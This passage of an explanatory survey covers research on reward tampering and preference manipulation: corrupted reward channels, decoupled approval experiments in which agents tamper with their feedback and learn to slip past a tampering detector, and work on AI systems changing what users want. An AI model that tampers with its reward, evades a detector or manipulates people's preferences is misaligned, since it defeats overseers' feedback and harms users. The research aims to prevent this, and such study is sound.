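They then assumed that only a few situations were corrupt and that good rewards were common. Even so, a robot that maximizes the reading can do almost as badly as possible. Surprisingly, so can a robot that tries to maximize the true reward and treats readings as evidence of it. The robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, so nothing ever contradicts the false reading.

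Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which the system can learn about one situation while it is in another. For instance, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose at most one room corrupts what the robot learns there. The robot is told in the kitchen and the hall that the shower is worth 0, and in the shower that it is worth 1. If the true value were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt, so the true value must be 0. In general, if at most q situations are corrupt, the robot can learn the true rewards as long as it can observe each one either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2q situations.

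As with panels of raters, voting fails when the reports share a source, for instance if the robot persuades the person in the kitchen, who then tells the person in the hall. Everitt and colleagues consider their assumption natural for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the robot is. They say that errors in people's own judgement probably call for different assumptions.

When the system can't get feedback from elsewhere, "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests *quantilisation*. The robot sets a threshold, lists every situation whose observed reward is above it, and picks one at random. A robot that always seeks the highest reading goes to the shower, where a short circuit inflates its observed reward. A robot that picks at random from a thousand high-reward situations will probably avoid the shower. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt, the best threshold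 is about 0.97, and the robot's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation assumes that high rewards are plentiful and that the robot can stay wherever it likes. Demski suggests treating endorsement similarly, by choosing among options that people would endorse strongly instead of searching for the one they would endorse most.

### Asking about one action while taking another

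Three years later, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, applied decoupling to individual actions. An overseer scores how good an action would be, taking its long-term effects into account, and the system tries to earn a high score for its next action only. At each step:

1. The system picks an action to take, at random, according to its current tendencies.
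2. It picks a second action separately, in the same way, and asks the overseer about that one.
3. It takes the first action and receives the score for the second.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the score.

Suppose the system can either do its task, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next score the system receives.

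| Action taken | Action the overseer scores | Score received |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | 1 |
| Task | Button | 0 |
| Button | Task | 11 |
| Button | Button | 10 |

In ordinary training, the overseer always scores the action the system took, so only the top and bottom rows occur. The task earns 1 and the button earns 10, and the system learns to press the button. With *decoupled approval*, all four rows occur. If the system chooses each action half the time, the task's average score is 6 and the button's is 5, so training favours the task. Pressing the button still inflates scores, but it inflates both by the same amount on average:

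average score received for an action = true approval of that action + average corruption

The last term is the same whichever action the overseer scores, so it can't change their order.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where a system collects apples. The system's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the system could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the system received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They combined approval with two standard learning algorithms: Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, and policy gradients, which directly adjust the probability of choosing each action.

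| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
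| Rewards that moving the blocks could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

The system in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that figure. Much of the improvement came from scoring each action by itself, since a system that optimizes only its next score has no reason to seek out opportunities to tamper. Without decoupling, though, such a system still tampered when it came across an opportunity on the way to the apples.

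The penalty failed even though the detector behind it missed no episodes with tampering when the researchers tested it on a system that had trained without it. The system that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. Again, a detector that worked well as a check became much less useful as a training signal. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on detection, and the simulated overseer in these tests did not try to penalise tampering.

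The tests show what the methods reward, but the approval came from a neural network that had already learned the true rewards, not from human overseers. Training ran for roughly 100 million steps. People would have to score many actions that the system never took, which means imagining their consequences. The results also come from only two training runs per method.

The more important limitation is the assumption that corruption affects every score equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, because some actions may raise only their own scores. For example, if a system persuades its trainers, they may approve of that persuasion without becoming more generous about anything else.

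Suppose pressing the button in the example adds 10 only when the overseer is scoring the button. The task's average score is then 1, while the button's is 10 times the share of steps on which the system presses it. Training therefore discourages pressing if the system starts out doing it 5% of the time, when the button averages 0.5, but reinforces it at 20%, when the button averages 2. The threshold is 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval may still avoid tampering in such cases if the dangerous actions are rare enough, but leave a proof to future work.

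Everitt and colleagues' version of decoupling can handle distortion of any size if it is confined to a few situations, whereas decoupled approval can handle distortion in every situation if it shifts all scores by the same amount. Neither corrects the feedback of a trainer who sincerely approves of having been manipulated and says so wherever and whenever the system asks. Demski's proposal is meant for that case, but it requires the system to recognise manipulation. Developers could combine it with decoupling, relying on the latter to avoid rewarding manipulation that nobody notices.

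### When a person's wants change

These methods assume that there is a true reward, which the feedback may not match. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens if the system changes what a person wants. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Both requests are sincere, and the assistant has to decide which to follow.

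The choice is harder when the assistant caused the change. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now values each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100, and he changes back if the system stops. Doing nothing is worth 0. The value of showing him conspiracy theories every time then depends on when Bob judges it:

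| Number of showings | Judged by Bob as he was at the start | Judged by Bob as he is each time | Judged by Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

Suppose a system can show a man material that he dislikes at first but comes to like once he has been shown it. A system that follows his original preferences will never show it to him. One that follows his final preferences will always show it, even if it has only one chance. One that adds up his reactions as they occur won't show it if it has one chance, but will if it has three, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial dislike.

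Following Bob's original preferences seems right only because he did not start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had already been one when the developers recorded his preferences, the system would keep him one, and it would convert him back if he ever had doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

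A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is roughly going by people's reactions as they occur. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that looks far enough ahead will change someone's preferences if their average reward would then be higher than it could ever be before the change. Making the system short-sighted prevents some of this influence but encourages other kinds. For example, clickbait gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it even though a far-sighted one may not.

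Final preferences can be a better guide because people often understand afterwards what was good for them. But using them leaves the system free to change the preferences it is judged by. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this option, since raters compare responses after reading them, when the responses may already have changed their minds. The hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues used with their shopping chatbot avoid part of the problem because the customer has new facts about the television when she rates the chatbot. They wouldn't help if the chatbot had changed what she wanted from a television.

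Carroll and colleagues examined eight such rules in all, and each had a serious drawback. One goes by the preferences Bob would have had if the system had never existed. This protects him, but it also prevents a tutor or a therapy chatbot from counting any improvement in what people want as a benefit. Another allows a policy, π, only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as doing nothing:

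value of π to θ ≥ value of doing nothing to θ, for every possible state of mind θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. The rule permits influence that every version of Bob would welcome. In the conspiracy case, it permits only doing nothing, because Bob as he is now objects to every showing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule would often be this restrictive, and suggest that developers should ask whether to build a system that can do nothing useful under it.

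They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the system is a running coach, and Bob hates his first run, loves running after that, and loses interest if the coaching stops. Many people would think the coach had done him a favour. The numbers show that Bob's preferences changed and how he felt before and after, but not what changed them. Telling him truthfully how running would affect his health is different from secretly playing on his fear of dying, although both might change his preferences in the same way.

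### Limits on influence

A more recent proposal, Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026), accepts that AI systems will change what people want and tries to limit how they do so. Kanwal and Tran argue that a rule that usually recommends doing nothing has little practical use. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits, which have different effects when applied to Bob.

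| Limit | What it requires | Would it protect Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system shouldn't cause lasting conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values | Only if his new interest conflicts with the rest of his life |
| Reflective endorsement | The person shouldn't regret what happened when looking back at the end | No, because by then he approves |
| Bounded influence | Preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast, compared with some baseline | Yes, if the limit is below a complete conversion |
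| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape someone's preferences shouldn't grow | Yes, if the theories are false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open | Probably, if it is unsure and his new beliefs would narrow his choices |

The limit on influence has two parts. If Δ_t is the distance at time t between the preferences that the system would produce and those that the baseline would produce, then

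Σ Δ_t ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every t

B caps the total change, and δ_max caps the change at any one time. Kanwal and Tran allow baselines other than a world without the system. For an educational system, the baseline might be what a human tutor would have done. They also acknowledge that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

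Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch, with no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences, how much change to allow and which baseline to use, and they say these choices involve value judgements as well as facts. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' final preferences, so it is useful only if the other limits have already protected the person reflecting.

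Epistemic integrity comes closest of the five to addressing how a preference came about. Caps on the size and speed of a change apply equally to sound arguments and tricks. Kanwal and Tran mention their own finding that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken beliefs about it, and that correcting those beliefs changes the preferences. A tutor who corrected them in a single lesson might exceed δ_max, while a chatbot that flattered the same students a little every day for a year could stay below it. Shen and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses. A rule against manipulation in this sense would allow the lesson and forbid the flattery, but a system following the rule would have to identify which of its own methods were manipulative.
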